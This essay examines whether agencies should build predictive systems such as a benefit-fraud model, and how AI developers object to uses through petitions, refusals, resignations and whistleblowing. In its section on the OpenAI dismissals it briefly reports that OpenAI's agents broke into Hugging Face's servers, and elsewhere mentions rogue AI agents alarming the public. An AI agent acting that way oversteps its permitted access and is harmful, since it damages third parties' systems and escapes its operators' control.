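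Srinivasan and Laird suggest that agencies adopt "no-go criteria", findings that would end the project. The Data Integration Support Center's *AI Use Case Development Checklist* (2026) covers 11 areas but isn't a pass/fail test. That makes it useful to many kinds of agency, but a team could complete it, find serious problems and continue the project.

### Can the system work?

Weighing benefits against harms makes sense only if a system has benefits. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that critics and policymakers too often assume that it does. They reviewed 283 cases of harm from AI failures between 2012 and 2021. Some systems had bugs, missing safeguards or exaggerated advertising, which their makers could have fixed. Others were built for impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face, when there is no plausible connection between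 the two.

A task can also be impossible in practice because the data doesn't exist. Predictive policing is one example, since police records are a poor measure of crime. A more capable model trained on the same records would only get better at predicting what the police will record.

Fraud detection has produced some of the worst failures. Raji and colleagues report that a Michigan system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Srinivasan and Laird describe a California system that led officials to invalidate 1.1 million benefit claims during the pandemic, more than half of them legitimate.

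### Predictions about individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, want to reverse the burden of proof. Their target is systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide how to treat that person, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. They argue that people should presume these systems illegitimate until developers show otherwise. They studied eight prominent examples and found seven recurring flaws:

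- A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- The target variable may not measure what matters. A model meant to find patients with the greatest health needs predicted their healthcare costs instead.
- The model may learn from people unlike those it judges.
- Much of life is unpredictable. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that could use 137.
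- Technical fixes can't remove unfairness between groups whose circumstances differ.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

The benefit-fraud case fits their definition only loosely, because the fraud has already happened when the model flags it and the model learns from past investigators' judgments. Wang and colleagues call this automating judgment, and say that it has all the limitations of human judgment except inconsistency. Most of the seven flaws still apply. For example, to give all 4,900 honest households a prompt hearing, the second city would need many of the staff the model was supposed to replace.

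Supporters of prediction reply that the alternatives are also poor. Officials judging case by case can be biased and inconsistent. Fixed rules are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby for rules that favour them. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but point out that simple formulas that people can work out by hand often match machine learning. When a resource is scarce, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

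Their evidence is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which they blame largely on developers' secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker reason to presume that every system of this kind fails.

### The costs of not building

If nobody builds a system, the existing process continues, and it may be worse. The same number of random checks would find far less fraud than the model does. Caseworkers who choose files by instinct may also single out certain neighbourhoods, and perhaps no one will ever measure their error rate. Chappidi and Singh cite a study in which members of the public were wary of using technology to solve every problem but also feared missing out on the benefits of tools that nobody developed.

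A strict burden of proof can also be impossible to meet, because developers may have to build a system to find out whether it works. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this argument by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

These are good reasons to compare a system with what would realistically happen without it, and to ask the same questions of the existing process, but they don't justify deploying it right away. A team can first try the model on old claims, where mistakes do far less harm than in use because they don't affect anyone's payments.

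### Should the city build the fraud model?

The city should first ask whether its target variable measures what matters. Once it has decided whether late wage reports count as fraud, it can investigate a random sample of claims to learn how much fraud there is.

That sample will also help show roughly whether the model can work. A random sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 40 frauds. If a trial model caught 32 of them, its measured success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

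The city should then look for a simpler remedy. A clearer form might prevent many of the late wage reports. The city could also compare claims with employers' wage records, which needs no machine learning. Suppose this comparison found 1,200 of the 2,000 frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims.

| | Frauds found | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage records | 1,200 | 980 | 55% |
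| Fraud model | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |

The model finds 400 more frauds than the wage records do, but it also flags 3,920 more honest claims, about ten for each extra fraud. If it really catches only 65% of frauds, it finds 100 more and flags about 39 more honest claims for each extra fraud.

In the first city, where a flag only prompts a caseworker to reread the file, not building the model could be expensive. At $3,000 per fraudulent claim, catching 400 more frauds would save $1.2 million a year. Reading the extra 4,320 files at half an hour each would take 2,160 hours, the work of one or two caseworkers. Even after paying for the model, the city might save much more than it spends. If the model finds only 100 more frauds, the savings fall to $300,000 and might not cover the costs. The city could therefore reasonably check wage records first and try the model in one district, provided that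 it agrees in advance what result would end the trial.

If the second city used a model to stop payments, it would recover the same money as it would with wage records but cut off 3,920 more honest households. It shouldn't build a model for that purpose. It also shouldn't suspend payments because of a mismatch in wage records, since that would still cut off 980 honest households.

Whoever makes the decision should record the actual reason. If the second city records only that the project lacked good data, a new manager may revive it as soon as a supplier offers better data. If the city instead records the objection that nobody should lose a payment before a caseworker has read the claim, the manager will have to answer it however accurate the new model is.

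## What can developers do when they object to a use?

An engineer at the supplier who objects to the second city's automatic suspensions can only withhold her own work or try to persuade someone who has the power to cancel the sale. A city official who thinks a fraud model is a bad idea, by contrast, can decline to order one.

### Seeing a problem and being able to fix it

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they ever had ethical concerns about a system and what they did next. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They left "ethics" undefined so that people could raise concerns that company checklists leave out. Respondents most often named military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

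Concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the business into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | An app that tracked employees' locations | The manager rejected a fix that switched tracking off outside the work site, because it was too much work |
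| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was used for surveillance | It was already in use, so he felt powerless and did as little as he could |
| The whole business | A payday lender | The engineer thought objecting would amount to asking the founders to close the company |

The respondents worked in a well-paid trade and had been programming for 17 years on average, but many lacked the power to get a problem fixed. Some had families to support, and one interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Another, who worked on aid projects, recalled a director warning that their career in that sector was "pretty much over". Friendly managers could also be an obstacle, because people didn't want to upset them.

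Widder and colleagues sought out people who had concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some indication, reporting that more than half of 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Some may have felt this only when it was too late to object. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on 40 interviews, found that developers had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

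### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Managers can tell from a resignation that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. People who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes more effort and may provoke retaliation.

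Managers listen more closely to someone who could easily leave, but if the people who care most leave first, nobody is left to complain. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people in place long enough to voice their objections.

An engineer who works on a fraud-detection model and objects to one of its uses can raise a concern, refuse a task, organise a petition, report the company to an authority, or resign.

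### Raising a concern or refusing a task

Engineers who raised concerns often did better when they gave managers a business reason to agree. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees feared that a system for identifying faces would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they agreed to a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The fraud engineer could argue that having a caseworker read each file would save the city from thousands of appeals.

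This doesn't work if the person in charge sees no downside. Another interviewee noticed that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, and suggested that the software mark borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

Refusing a task puts more pressure on managers. An engineer who thought a rushed hospital update would endanger patients refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Other engineers asked for a different project, which was easier for senior staff at companies with plenty of other work. One company let anyone opt out of working on military software.

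Some respondents refused secretly, which gave up voice altogether. One deliberately wrote a poor program for getting past spam filters.

### Project Maven

The industry's best-known employee protest was over Google's work on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using machine learning. Google supplied some of the technology. Early in 2018, around 4,000 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses.

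That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it soon published its AI principles, which it has since changed. This was less than the petitioners had asked for, because Google finished the contract and never promised to avoid military work altogether. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

But the protest had a lasting effect on Google's relationship with the Pentagon. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some officials there were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract.

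Protests are easier to organise at Google than at most companies, because thousands of people with similar jobs can find one another on internal channels. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers, including several successful campaigns. But most of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked outside the big technology companies, and one had tried to organise a union alone.

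### Alex Turner's campaign

Google staff faced a similar decision in early 2026, when Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Within days, OpenAI announced a deal and claimed it protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on. Turner reports that some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

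Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought Google would ignore another mass petition, or even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean then joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The Times reported that Google employees' part in the brief added to some officials' worries about the company.

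Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms. Under it, a review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on government contracts, and the AI staff would learn from a yearly report if executives overruled that body. He sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated it.

Google signed a classified agreement in late April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that, hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked CEO Sundar Pichai to reject it. Turner says the contract's ethical language isn't binding, and he left the company.

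Turner's essay is one party's account of private conversations, and he warns readers that they can't verify his characterisations. He can't know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai in private, but he infers from the weak terms that neither pushed hard. According to Turner, Google's position is that companies need to work with democratic governments, and that it weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He also acknowledges that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's.

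### Leaving

An engineer who resigns quietly often changes nothing, because the company hires someone else, as the replaceability argument predicts. For this reason, one of Widder and colleagues' respondents regretted turning down a contract and thought he should have taken it and done the work badly. But two interviewees may have ended projects by leaving. One believed he was the only person on his project with serious programming skills. The other, a contractor, heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left.

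Developers can resign and state their objections publicly. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would benefit society overall. Her reasons and the timing of her protest come from her own account. Google has not announced any change to its contracts in response.

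Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, note that chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown in the following days. Coxon may have hastened these calls, but rogue AI agents had already alarmed the public that summer, and executives had backed a related appeal in July.

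Observers may read a departure as a protest even when the person leaving gives another reason. When Jeff Dean left Google in August, his stated reason was the fun and freedom of starting a company, but Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the 2018 pledge.

### The July letter

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help with an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that governments could use these tools if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter's request was more limited than the call to slow down that some news reports described.

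Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories therefore ran much less risk than Google's petitioners, who were asking their employer to give up a customer. The companies had their own reason to agree, since each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. With their support, the letter can show legislators that concern is widespread inside the industry, but it isn't evidence that staff can overrule an unwilling employer.

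### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

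The two sides disagree about the reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

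OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with METR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons, Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

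Outsiders can't settle this from the published statements. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If so, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still shared more than his managers wanted. A company could also punish a real breach it would have overlooked in a less outspoken employee. OpenAI could give the three a written list of the alleged violations, which they could answer without publishing confidential material.

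The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever the motive. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with an auditor led to Korbak's dismissal may talk to auditors less. OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, which include clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Publishing those rules would be a good test of whether it does.

### What whistleblower law protects

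Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, often outside the organisation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections for some AI employees who do this. It covers staff at developers of the most advanced models who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

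If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help someone in a dispute like the one at OpenAI only if she had made a protected report, and talking to METR, a private organisation, would not by itself count as one.

The act doesn't cover most of the objections described here. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the act gives little help to an engineer who objects to a lawful Pentagon use. A federal law protects defence contractors' employees who tell Congress or an inspector general, among others, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or about illegality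 connected with a contract. It doesn't protect an employee merely because she thinks a lawful contract is wrong.

The EU has a similar gap. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, senators introduced a bill in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to protect AI workers more broadly.

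The Californian act doesn't cover the fraud engineer because her model is far too small. California's general employment law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law, for example that the city was suspending payments without giving claimants the hearing it owed them. If local law allowed the suspensions, she could lose her job for complaining about them to a newspaper.

### Should an objector stay?

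People who stay argue that they keep some influence over what happens next. According to Turner, Hassabis tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, failed, and concluded that trust and a role in decisions worked better. He doubted that a board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that a person with a role in decisions faces the same pressure, with shares and friendships at stake, and that Hassabis's role produced no binding limit in the Pentagon contract.

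That is a fair challenge, though Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. Hirschman described another danger, which he saw in the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. Officials who opposed the war became known as the dissenters, and colleagues could hear them out and then discount their views as predictable. People who stay to have influence can guard against this by deciding beforehand what result would make them leave.

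Departures can also hurt the people who stay. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after its two leaders left in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His public criticism may have done some good, but OpenAI lost a senior person who would have argued for safety in its meetings.

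Developers who stay can also end up supporting the use they oppose. Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 weapons pledge break it by improving a model that their company supplies without binding limits to a military. The argument applies most clearly to people who build the model. Someone like Liguori, who works on electricity grids, contributes much less directly, although her reputation and skill still help the company.

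Another objection is that engineers, like the companies they work for, have no mandate to decide defence policy, and may know less about a threat than a general does. But an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon decides only what she will do herself. The objection is stronger against staff who try to stop a whole company from selling, particularly if no other company has a comparable product. Even then, the executives who sign or reject the contract aren't elected either.

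Expertise gives engineers a reason to speak that other citizens don't have. If they know that a model often mistakes civilians for soldiers, officials need to hear it, and the ACM code requires its members to report signs of danger. This duty covers only matters within their expertise, such as the model's error rate. An engineer has no more authority than any other citizen on whether a war is just.

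### When protest changed a decision

Google employees petitioned in both 2018 and 2026, but the company gave way only in 2018. The 2018 petition was larger, with about 4,000 signatures from a workforce less than half its present size. Google also risked less by refusing in 2018. By April 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms, and several competitors had accepted them. To change Pichai's mind, staff would have had to threaten Google with more harm than the government could.

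Turner thought a few irreplaceable people could have done that. He avoided relying on a large group because Google could break it up with retention bonuses. Nobody knows whether he was right, because there is no public evidence that Dean ever threatened to leave over the contract. The smaller cases fit his reasoning better. The hospital engineer and the contractor whose client gave up both did work that their managers couldn't easily reassign, and the face-recognition researcher offered his managers a cheaper alternative.

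People chose to publicise these cases or describe them to researchers, so we can't use them to estimate how often objections succeed. But they suggest that the fraud engineer should first go to her manager with the colleague who writes the payment software, before the supplier signs with the second city. The two could say that they won't build automatic suspension but will build a version that waits for a caseworker's decision. The supplier could still make the sale with that version, whereas replacing both of them would delay it.
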